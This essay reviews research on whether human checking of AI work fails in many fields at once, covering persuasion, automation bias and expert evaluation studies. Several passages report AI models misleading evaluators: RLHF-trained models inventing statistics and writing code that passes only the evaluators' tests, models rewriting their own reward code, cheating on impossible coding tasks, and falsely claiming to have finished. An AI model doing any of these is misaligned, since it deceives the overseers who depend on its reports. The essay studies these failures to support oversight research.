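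It's less clear that any of this applies to well-written AI reports, because better prose makes a new claim easier to read without making it familiar. Schmidt and Heck point out that F could reflect familiarity or recognition as well as ease of processing. Attempts to make statements easier to process in other ways, such as changing the visual contrast, have had mixed results.

Evaluators are also supposed to look for mistakes. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* reports that repetition has no effect on how true statements seem when people focus on accuracy, whether they have seen a lot of advertising or a little. This is reassuring about an evaluator who is concentrating on whether each claim is true, but less so about one who is skimming a long document.

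### Resisting irrelevant neuroscience

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) found a more encouraging result for experts. They asked people to rate explanations of 18 psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that this happens because people have trouble taking somebody else's point of view. The bad one only restated the finding, by saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some versions of each explanation also mentioned brain scans of the frontal lobe, which added nothing to the logic.

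The study tested 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. The irrelevant neuroscience raised novices' and students' ratings of the bad explanations but not experts', and it made experts less satisfied with the good ones.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, repeated the study online with 430 people, from some without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Again, the irrelevant neuroscience mostly helped the ratings of people with less expertise. In their statistical model, the benefit disappears at about 3.3 on a scale from 0 to 5, where 3 means a degree in the natural sciences and 4 means a doctorate in neuroscience or a related field. A general scientific education may therefore provide most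 of the protection. (The model assumes that each step on the scale has the same effect, so the exact figure isn't reliable.)

Experts were not significantly better than others at telling good explanations from bad ones, and some gave the circular explanations two or three points out of a possible three. They apparently found it easier to ignore the neuroscience than to notice that an explanation was circular. In an earlier study that Väth and colleagues cite, experts distinguished the two much more clearly, rating good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66 on a scale from −3 to 3.

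A meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants found that irrelevant neuroscience had a mild effect on laypeople's judgments. The effect was stronger when people rated their satisfaction than when they gave a verdict in a mock trial or judged how convincing something was. Oversight usually ends in a verdict, so satisfaction ratings may exaggerate the danger.

Evidence is mixed on whether irrelevant information makes explanations more appealing in other subjects. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, found that across several sciences, people preferred explanations that contained irrelevant information from a more basic science. But *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (2025) describes three preregistered experiments that failed to reproduce this preference, for example with chemistry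 jargon in explanations of biology. Length may be a more general cue. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, found that people were also more satisfied with longer explanations.

### Two kinds of polish

Differences between the tasks could explain why knowledge protected people in only one of them. Participants in the repetition experiments quickly judged a single fact and could do so without reasoning about it. Weisberg and colleagues asked people whether an explanation explained anything, which is harder to answer from a feeling of familiarity.

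More importantly, the neuroscientists were experts in the subject that misled the others, so they could see that mentioning the frontal lobe added nothing. But knowing which ocean is largest gives people no insight into how repetition affects them. A neuroscientist might be as vulnerable to repetition as anyone else.

This suggests that AI reports could mislead through two kinds of polish, one specific to a field and one general. An invented statistic about kidney function will probably impress a lawyer more than a doctor, who knows what a plausible value is. But medical training may not help the doctor resist a confident tone, clear headings and smooth sentences, so this general polish could mislead experts in many fields at once. To test this, researchers could give neuroscientists the same weak explanations in clumsy and in polished prose, with and without irrelevant brain scans. If polished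 prose raised their ratings and brain scans didn't, expertise would be protecting them only against tricks from their own field.

### Persuasion by AI

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) measured how persuasive 19 language models were on 707 political issues, in three experiments with nearly 77,000 people. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Model size and tailoring arguments to the individual made less difference. The methods that increased persuasion also made the models' claims less accurate.

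In the threshold model, the demand on evaluators rises with AI's general ability. If persuasiveness depends more on training and instructions than on general ability, how much it adds to that demand depends on developers' decisions. This added demand could jump in every field with a single release, or stay level for years while AI gets better at everything else.

AI is now more persuasive than human experts in written conversation, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). The study compared AI and experts as persuaders, so it is not evidence about how well experts would resist persuasion. Persuasion can also bring people closer to the truth. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

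Some evidence suggests that persuasion varies little with the circumstances. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments on political advertisements and found small effects whatever the context, message, sender or audience. But most political disputes have no answer that an expert could know. Someone who changes her mind about immigration after talking to a chatbot might still immediately reject a wrong tax calculation. Experiments on political opinion are therefore a poor guide to whether specialist knowledge protects evaluators from persuasion.

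### How training for approval changes errors

Persuasion researchers deliberately make models persuasive. RLHF could have a similar effect without anyone intending it, because it rewards whatever evaluators approve of. Suppose a model makes 10 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and evaluators catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, or 11 in total. Training could remove those 11 errors, or it could teach the model to disguise them, making the obvious ones subtle.

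| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Catch rate | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 10 | 55% | 9 |
| Training removes the errors caught | 1 | 8 | 28% | 6.5 |
| Training disguises the errors caught | 1 | 19 | 24% | 15.3 |

The evaluators' catch rate falls by about half whether training removes errors or only disguises them, although the evaluators are as good as before. However, they miss fewer errors when training removes them and far more when it only disguises them.

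Bowkis and colleagues list this selection for hard-to-catch errors as one of five reasons why mistakes in AI-generated alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, could be harder to spot than mistakes in research by humans. The other four reasons don't depend on training for approval.

AI systems may make mistakes that a person wouldn't, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an AI agent might put a test for deceptive behaviour in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. AI can also produce so much research that reviewers have to rush. Some of its arguments may use concepts that people can't follow.

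The remaining reason is that copies of one model, or models with similar training, tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten reports support a conclusion and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all rely on a single assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is at least 10%. A reviewer who treats the reports as independent will be far too confident. They would also read the same mistaken assumption ten times, which could make it seem truer if the illusory truth effect applies.

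All five reasons could plausibly apply to medicine or law. But Bowkis and colleagues make their argument about alignment research, where a missed mistake could come to light through a catastrophe, unlike in most fields. Their argument therefore supports the idea that checking becomes harder across fields, but not that the consequences are equally serious in each.

### An experiment on approval and correctness

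*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks with known answers to test whether training a model for human approval makes its work better or only more convincing.

In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Most people could read less than a quarter of the passage in that time. In the second task, a model wrote a short program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and could run it on their own test cases.

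Wen and colleagues trained two models on the passage questions, one using a reward model trained on people's ratings of arguments about similar questions and the other using a reward model trained on the public's votes on Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

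The table compares each model before and after training. The catch rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and source of reward | Increase in approval | Evaluators' judgements that were wrong | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Passage questions, general chat votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
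| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

Training hardly made the models' answers more correct, so it seems to have disguised errors rather than removed them. The first result is especially bad because, after the models' training, evaluators were right only 41.5% of the time about questions with two possible answers, which is worse than tossing a coin. They would also have done better by accepting every answer, unless the model itself was right less than 41.5% of the time. Oversight had very probably failed by the definition used here.

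Evaluators did worse after the models were trained, but not because they stopped trying. They used the full three minutes on passage questions both before and after the training, and on programs they spent slightly longer afterward (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The decline was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of evaluators doing worse in each condition. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead of human approval, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from what the training rewarded, not from reinforcement learning itself.

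The experiment has important limitations. Evaluators had little time and could only mark an answer right or wrong. The models were small even by the standards of 2024, with about 7 billion parameters. The programming reward also shared the evaluators' weakness, because it rewarded the model for passing simple tests whether or not the program worked. A developer with a fuller set of tests would have given the model less incentive to learn to write faulty programs that pass simple tests.

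Models can still mislead people about their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite 2026 tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default on impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. They also mention false mathematical proofs that look compelling. These results show that the problem persists in much stronger models, but not how often an evaluator would believe such a claim. Bowkis and colleagues think many of these errors are still relatively easy to catch.

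Better detection tools may not solve the problem. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, which looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. An earlier probe of this kind had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but their version did little better than chance on their own programming model. Experiments with deliberately planted flaws may therefore be a poor guide to errors that models learn to hide without anyone intending it.

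### From one field to many

Oversight would be more likely to fail in many fields at once if a model that learned to mislead evaluators in one field could then mislead them in others. Wen and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the two tasks and tested each only on the task it had learned, so they didn't test whether this ability transfers.

The models seem to have learned behaviors quite specific to each subject. On questions about a passage, the trained models invented more believable evidence, chose quotations that supported the wrong answer and argued more consistently. In one case, a model defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as the reason for agreeing.

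The programming model instead learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed others. It also wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied even more on those tests. In one example, the program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The model's earlier attempt had passed 58.3% of the full set, but its mistake was easy to find. Neither this tactic nor the invented statistics used to defend the wrong answer about publishing would work in the other task.

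The human weakness behind these tricks may be more general. The chat votes came from people who were asking about all sorts of things, yet rewarding a model for what those people liked cut the rate at which people caught its wrong answers about long passages by 23.5 percentage points. Rewarding approval of similar arguments cut it by 24.1 points. This is evidence that rewarding what one group likes in ordinary chat can help a model mislead a different group in another setting. It isn't evidence that the model's tricks carry over, because the model was still trained on passage questions.

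The effects on the two tasks were also similar in size. In log-odds, the catch rate fell by about 0.99 for both passage models and 0.78 for programming. A shared load would produce roughly this pattern, but the similarity could also be a coincidence, since there were only two tasks, and they used different models, rewards and time limits.

Other experiments show that bad behaviour can spread from one kind of task to another. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained models on tasks where they could earn rewards through simple tricks such as flattery. A small share of the time, the models then rewrote the code that set their own reward, although they hadn't practised doing this. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user. It then gave harmful or deceptive answers to some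 questions unrelated to programming.

These experiments measured models' tendency to misbehave, not their success at fooling people. Training on programming could make a model more likely to try to mislead a doctor without making it better at producing mistakes that doctors overlook. Wen and colleagues' programming model succeeded at misleading evaluators because its training rewarded it for passing the kind of simple test they would use. If a model has to practice on a particular kind of checker to mislead it, the skill will spread to other fields less easily than the tendency. Confident writing is probably an exception, because it works the same way in any subject.

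Researchers could settle this by training a model on approval from lawyers alone and having doctors check its medical answers before and after the training. They would need to keep the model's medical accuracy constant and include some evaluators without a medical background. If the share of errors doctors caught fell as much as the share lawyers caught, the effect of the training would have spread from law to medicine. If only the evaluators without a medical background got worse, medical knowledge would be protecting the doctors. Wen and colleagues didn't compare evaluators of different ability in either task, so their results don't show whether specialists would have been misled less.

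Checking could get harder in many fields at once even if tricks learned in one field don't work in others. Developers usually train one general-purpose model on feedback about many subjects, so the model could learn a separate trick for each subject, and all of these tricks would reach users in the same release. The difficulty would increase most in fields where human approval provides most of the training signal, as it might in law. It would increase less where a computer can check the full answer, as in much of mathematics, and in fields too small for developers to collect much feedback.

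## Experiments in which people check AI answers in several fields

Wen and colleagues used different evaluators for each of their two tasks. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which the same people checked a model's answers on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language with few speakers. These experiments come about as close as any to directly testing whether checking fails in several fields together.

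### Laypeople and a model that is usually right

In Study 1, 192 members of the public each answered four two-choice questions, one per topic. For each question, they first guessed on their own, then questioned GPT-3.5 about it, typically for several minutes, and gave a final answer. The model answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants knew that it was right most of the time, but they could not look anything up.

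Participants got 55% of answers right alone and 71% after talking to the model. If they had simply accepted the model's answer every time, they would have got 75%. (Half of them also read AI-written arguments for both options, which helped when the model was wrong but not overall.)

People could partly tell when the model was wrong, but they still moved towards its wrong answers. On average, someone who started out undecided would have ended up about 82% sure of the model's answer if it was right and 69% sure if it was wrong.

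The model gave each of the 192 participants one wrong answer, and 72 of them (about 38%) chose the right option anyway. Since participants overall were right 71% of the time, they must also have rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. For every 100 answers, they corrected about 9 wrong ones and rejected about 13 right ones.

These two rates can be turned into a single number that allows comparisons between groups. If f is the share of wrong answers that evaluators fix and s is the share of right answers that they spoil, checking makes no difference overall when the AI's error rate is:

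**e = s / (f + s)**

Checking does more harm than good when the AI's error rate is below the break-even rate, so a group with a low break-even rate can keep helping until the AI is very accurate. For Study 1 the break-even rate is about 32%, and the model was wrong 25% of the time, so checking was already making results worse. The formula assumes that f and s stay the same as the AI improves. The prevalence effect suggests they wouldn't, so the formula is better for comparing groups than for forecasting.

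Even the 38% figure overstates how well the evaluators did. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers tested it beforehand. In another 12, success had little to do with checking. Some of these participants learned nothing useful, and a few had apparently meant to choose the other option. In the remaining 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several of its replies. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions won't work on a model that is consistently wrong.

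General reasoning ability didn't help much either. Numeracy test scores had a correlation of only 0.25 with accuracy, and scores on a test of reflective thinking weren't significantly correlated with it.

Study 1 can't show much about differences between fields, because its design removed both differences that could make checking fail in one field before another. The researchers picked four topics on which GPT-3.5 was right about 75% of the time, so the AI was equally strong in each. Most participants knew little about any of the topics, so they had almost no specialist margin. The threshold model predicts that checking in such fields will fail at the same time, whether or not shared limits are the cause.

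### Twenty minutes of online research

People had much more time in Study 2. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on the same topics. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI tools. Half of them also received a list of AI-written questions to look into. The freelancers earned $17.50 per question, and those in a second wave also earned a bonus for right answers.

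Despite their research, the freelancers got 74% right without the list and 73% with it, about the same as if they had accepted every answer.

Research also made them more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Their notes suggest that one reason was that many took a failure to find anything against the answer as evidence for it. That habit could mislead people in any subject, so it is a plausible shared limit, but someone who knows the subject has a better idea of where to look for contrary evidence. Experts reviewed the questions the AI suggested for the 12 wrong answers and thought only 39% were likely to lead a layperson towards the truth. The freelancers couldn't tell which questions those were. A later version of the paper, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), adds that the bias may be weaker when evaluation is easier, for example because the judges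 are experts.

A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as the others, but their scores were far more spread out, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 to 6 in the groups that saw AI answers. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw the AI's answers, and another two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people is a small sample, but the pattern is what we would expect if AI answers pull everyone towards the AI's own accuracy. This would help the weakest evaluators but remove most of what the strongest could have added.

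Recchia and colleagues fit a statistical model that allowed for differences between topics and apparently found almost none, though differences between individual questions were large. The study covered only four topics, and AI accuracy was again about 75%, so it is weak evidence that laypeople are equally poor checkers in every field.

In the same statistical model, professional experience in medicine or law had no significant benefit, and neither did having learned a constructed language. This is a poor test of whether specialists check answers better in their own field. The model estimated whether people with medical experience did better across all 48 questions, including those on law and Lojban, so any advantage on the medical questions would have been diluted. There were also few specialists among the 116 participants, of whom 16 reported experience in medicine, 10 in law and 3 in constructed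 languages.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2023 and are far weaker than current models. A current model would probably get many more of these questions right, so laypeople's corrections would do even more harm. Laypeople might also defer to it more, which would reduce the harm but would hardly count as oversight.

### What evaluators know that the model doesn't

An earlier experiment had a much more encouraging result. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested an approach called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then try to get reliable answers from the model, and the researchers use experts or an answer key to judge how well they did.

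Participants talked to a 52-billion-parameter model about multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, and QuALITY, a collection of questions about stories of about 5,000 words. They had only five minutes for each QuALITY question.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
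| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did much better than the people or the model did alone. However, these results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues recruited five for each task and excluded the top scorer (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY without help). They had good reason to, because sandwiching needs people who are weaker than the model. But the results therefore don't show what happens when stronger people check the model's work, which matters for questions about specialist knowledge.

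Participants thought that cross-examining the model had helped. They asked for definitions and specific facts, put each option to it separately, and restarted the conversation to see whether its answers changed. They learned to trust it on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. (That lesson dated quickly, given how good models have since become at mathematics.)

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and proposed a different explanation. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they didn't. Each extra message was associated with a 7% drop in the odds of being right, and with a 15% drop in a replication using a stronger model. This suggests that participants often gave their own answer if they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy can be more accurate than either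 the person or the model alone, without anyone spotting a mistake in the model's reasoning.

The number of messages is weak evidence on its own, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. Cross-examination could help and still show this pattern. But the accuracy figures provide a separate check. Suppose people know a share k of the answers for certain and guess the rest. With four options, they score k + (1 − k)/4 alone, so a score of 57.2% means that k is about 43%. If they accept the model's answer to everything else, and the model is right 57.2% of the time, they should score:

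**0.43 + 0.57 × 57.2% ≈ 75.6%**

Participants actually scored 75.4% on MMLU. The simple strategy can therefore account for the whole gain there, if the model was right as often on questions people knew as on those they didn't. On QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72.0%, about 5 points below the real score. Checking the model's answers may explain the difference, since many participants asked the model for quotations and looked for them in the story.

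The calculation also helps explain why Study 1 went so badly. A score of 55% on questions with two options means people knew only about 10% of the answers. Even if they had used that knowledge perfectly, they would have raised the model's 75% to 77.5%, and they lost more than those 2.5 points by rejecting the model's correct answers.

#### Staggered failure that converges

An evaluator who uses this strategy improves on the AI only when the evaluator knows the answer and the AI gets it wrong. If e is the AI's error rate, this happens on a share k × e of questions. The benefit differs between fields because it depends on specialist knowledge, but it shrinks in every field as the AI improves.

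Suppose doctors know 60% of the answers they check, lawyers 30% and historians 10%, and each group changes 1 answer in every 100 from right to wrong. The table shows the net number of answers per 100 that checking corrects.

| AI's error rate | Medicine | Law | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 23 | 11 | 3 |
| 10% | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 5% | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2% | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| 1% | −0.4 | −0.7 | −0.9 |

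Checking stops helping in history when the AI's error rate falls below 10%, in law at about 3.3% and in medicine at about 1.7%. Knowledge sets this order. If errors halved every year in all three fields, checking would stop helping in law about 1.6 years after history, and in medicine a year after law. But the benefits of checking become similar across the fields much sooner. They range from 3 to 23 answers when the AI is wrong 40% of the time. By the time it is wrong 2% of the time, doctors' checking still helps, but adds almost nothing.

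Real models might not make mistakes evenly across questions. Models train on textbooks, which contain much of what specialists know, so AI may stop making mistakes on the questions that specialists can answer before it stops making them on others. Specialists would then lose their advantage sooner. But a doctor who can recognise a bad argument about a question she couldn't have answered herself would keep her advantage for longer. Oversight of very capable AI would need this skill, and the MMLU result provides little evidence that the participants had it.

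Older research on human-AI teams is consistent with this. Recchia and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) of 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, although the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear effect. Teams tended to do worse than this baseline when making decisions and better than it when creating content. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

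If that pattern held for checking, oversight would tend to fail in each field soon after AI became better than people at the work. The timing of these failures would then depend heavily on how uneven AI's abilities are across fields. But the meta-analysis reports averages, mostly from experiments done before capable chatbots existed, and many of its experiments didn't test people checking finished work.

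### Experience and bad advice in medicine

If specialist knowledge protects evaluators, more experienced people should be harder to mislead. The clearest test is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into standard categories after seeing a category for each that they believed a new AI product had suggested. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to win the radiologists' trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. The last column of the table below applies the break-even formula to the results.

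| Radiologists' experience | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

Junior and senior radiologists differed in accuracy by less than 3 percentage points when the AI's suggestion was right and by nearly 26 points when it was wrong. A hospital that measured its radiologists' overall accuracy with a good AI system could therefore see almost no difference between junior and senior staff, because the system would rarely be wrong.

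At the experiment's error rate of 12 in 40, only the very experienced radiologists did better than the suggestions alone, by about 1 percentage point. The other two groups made the results worse. Experience clearly delays failure, but perhaps not for long. If the AI's error rate fell from 51% to 28%, less than one halving, it would pass the break-even points of all three groups. The real figures are likely to differ, because the experiment used simulated advice that was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

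Experience gave more protection in a study of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists examined 20 scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, with and without a commercial AI tool. In half the scans, the tool had marked at least one aneurysm that wasn't there.

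Without the tool, inexperienced radiologists were certain 63% of the time that there was no aneurysm at these places. With the tool, this fell to 23%. Among moderately experienced radiologists it fell from 60% to 47%, which could easily be chance, and among very experienced ones it stayed at 63%. The inexperienced group also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these false findings, up from 9. Each group had only three radiologists, so the exact figures aren't reliable.

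The most experienced radiologists may have resisted wrong advice here, but not in the mammogram study, because this advice was easier to check. When AI wrongly marks an aneurysm, an expert can look at that spot and recognise a harmless loop in a vessel. A category for a whole mammogram is a more general judgement, with no single place to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with wrong advice. If so, specialists could lose much of their protection as AI moves from marking images to writing whole treatment plans.

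Some effects of the aneurysm tool didn't depend on experience. All three groups worked faster with it, the least experienced by 28%, the middle group by 19% and the most experienced by 23%. Many radiologists also assumed that its makers had designed it to miss very few aneurysms, and they worried little about any it might have missed. The study tested false alarms, so it doesn't show whether the most experienced radiologists would have found an aneurysm that the tool had missed.

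Two of the radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up a finding they doubted, in case of legal trouble. They would still know enough to doubt the finding, but their doubt wouldn't affect what happened to the patient.

#### Chatbot advice on diagnosis

Doctors can also make mistakes when a chatbot gives them written advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using and questioning AI. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. One group could consult accurate recommendations from GPT-4o, while the other group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases.

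The doctors' reasoning scored 84.9% with accurate advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, it was about 28 points on each of them, and perhaps 40 points among doctors who read the advice.

So neither a medical degree nor a course on AI was enough to protect participants from flawed AI advice. But the trial included no laypeople, who might have been affected far more. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

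Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 doctors access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access. The doctors with access must have ignored or overruled a lot of good advice. The model is now old, but the result illustrates why expertise doesn't automatically lower the break-even error rate. A specialist confident enough to reject bad advice may also reject good advice. In the mammogram study, the most experienced radiologists departed from correct suggestions nearly as often as the least experienced.

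Later trials have been somewhat more positive. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions one in which AI modestly improved doctors' performance and others that suggest larger benefits when doctors also receive training. But its own test of spoken AI help during simulated consultations found signs of overreliance.

### Experts in law, medicine, programming and Lojban

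Experiments on doctors can't show whether lawyers or programmers would keep their advantage for longer. The best comparison comes from *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a collection of datasets that wasn't designed to compare fields. Specialists marked errors in solutions and arguments from several fields so that researchers could test whether AI models find the same errors. *FindTheFlaws* also compares other experts' judgements with the agreed answers to see how well people do at the same task.

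The first two columns of figures below come from those comparisons, and the third is the break-even error rate that they imply.

| What the experts judged | Errors caught | Right items flagged as wrong | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs for coding competitions | 97.8% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Sentences about Lojban grammar | 86.7% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Sentences about law | 81.6% | 3.6% | 4.2% |
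| Sentences about surgery | 89.7% | 8.5% | 8.7% |
| Answers to hard medical questions | 44.4% | 8.1% | 15.4% |

If we take this table at face value, the AI's error rate would have to halve about four times between the first failure and the last. This spread is much wider than the one between junior and senior radiologists, and it suggests that failures would be staggered rather than happen all at once.

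The comparison has several problems. Experts judged whole programs and answers in some rows and single sentences in others. The surgery figures come from a majority vote of three clinicians, while the law and Lojban figures come from one expert each. The lowest rates also rest on very few mistakes. The 1.2% rate for Lojban, for example, is one wrongly flagged sentence out of 83 correct ones. *FindTheFlaws* also left out sentences on which its specialists disagreed, which makes expert checking look easier than it is.

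In the two medical rows, experts caught 90% of the errors in sentences about surgery but only 44% of the wrong answers to hard medical questions. The researchers had deliberately chosen hard questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong, and even the clinicians who wrote the reference judgements agreed with the official answers only a little more than half the time. In Study 2, results also differed greatly between questions but hardly at all between topics. A single date for the failure of checking in medicine may therefore be misleading. Doctors could lose the ability to check difficult diagnoses years before routine ones, and the same could be true of lawyers checking contracts. Failures would then be spread over time within each field, and the periods over which different fields fail could overlap.

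Programmers did best, probably because they had to support their verdicts with test cases and so didn't have to rely on reading the code. Checking could still fail earlier in programming than in surgery if AI reaches a 0.9% error rate on such programming problems before it reaches 8.7% in surgery.

AI models were also uneven at finding errors. The models that *FindTheFlaws* tested, from early 2025 or before, matched or beat the experts on several of the datasets, but every model did clearly worse than the human expert on Lojban. Few people write in Lojban, so models have had little of it to learn from. If the staggered view is right, human checking should last in fields like this, although newer models may have caught up.

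The legal, surgical and Lojban material came from the same sources as the questions in Study 1, which allows a rough comparison between experts and laypeople. Experts caught between 82% and 90% of faulty sentences, while laypeople who could question the AI fixed 38% of its wrong answers. The tasks differed, so the gap doesn't measure the advantage of expertise exactly, but it is too large to ignore. It also suggests that Study 1 found failure in four fields at once because laypeople did the checking. Lawyers, surgeons and Lojban speakers might well have improved on GPT-3.5 in their own fields.

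#### Finding the actual error

An evaluator can reject a wrong answer without knowing what is wrong with it, so *FindTheFlaws* also tested whether experts identified the same error as the reference judgements. They did so for 87% of flawed sentences about Lojban and 85% of those about surgery, but for only 59% of those about law and 34% of wrong answers to hard medical questions. Part of the gap may reflect reasonable disagreement about the main error, especially in law.

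Experts did worst when an argument reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. In one test, programmers read explanations that correctly said whether a program worked but misdescribed why. They identified the agreed problem only 26% of the time, compared with 60% when the explanation's conclusion was wrong. Both AI models and people often missed subtle flaws when the conclusion was right.

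This could matter more as AI improves, because a larger share of its conclusions will be right. Evaluators would then have less practice at finding bad reasoning and less reason to look for it. Nobody appears to have run the same test on lawyers or doctors, but if they also stop looking for bad reasoning once they agree with a conclusion, their ability to check reasoning could decline at about the same time, even if they can still spot wrong conclusions in their own fields.

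### The missing experiment

No study has used the same design across several fields and successive models. Study 1 covered four topics but used one model and mostly laypeople. Study 2 used a better model but also changed the participants, the time limit and the method of checking, so the two studies don't establish a trend. Bowman and colleagues repeated their experiment with a stronger model but didn't compare specialists in different fields. The radiology experiments compared people with different levels of experience within one profession.

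A suitable experiment would have doctors, lawyers and programmers each check AI work from all three fields, so each person was a specialist in one field and an outsider in two. New groups would repeat it with each major model, under the same time limits. Researchers would record how many errors each group fixed and how many right answers it spoiled, then compare how often the AI was wrong with the error rate at which the group's fixes and spoiled answers would cancel out. If specialists stopped helping in all three fields within one or two model releases, that would support the idea that oversight fails in many fields at about the same time. If doctors still improved on the AI several releases after lawyers had stopped, oversight would be failing at different times in different fields.

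The experiment would get more expensive each time it was repeated with a more accurate model. A set of 200 answers contains 50 errors if the model is wrong 25% of the time, but only 2 if it is wrong 1% of the time, so researchers would need 5,000 answers to get 50. They could save money by planting errors, as the trial in Pakistan did, but planted errors can be unrepresentative of the errors a model makes.

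## Records from courts, clinics, journals and software teams

Until someone runs that experiment, the best substitute is the record of what happened when people started using AI at work. The table lists problems that arose between 2023 and 2026 in five kinds of checking, with their dates.

| What people check | First clear sign | Best count or rate | Limit that seems to bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations in court filings | June 2023, when a New York judge penalised lawyers for citing invented cases | 2,184 decisions worldwide by October 2026 | Time, or willingness to spend it |
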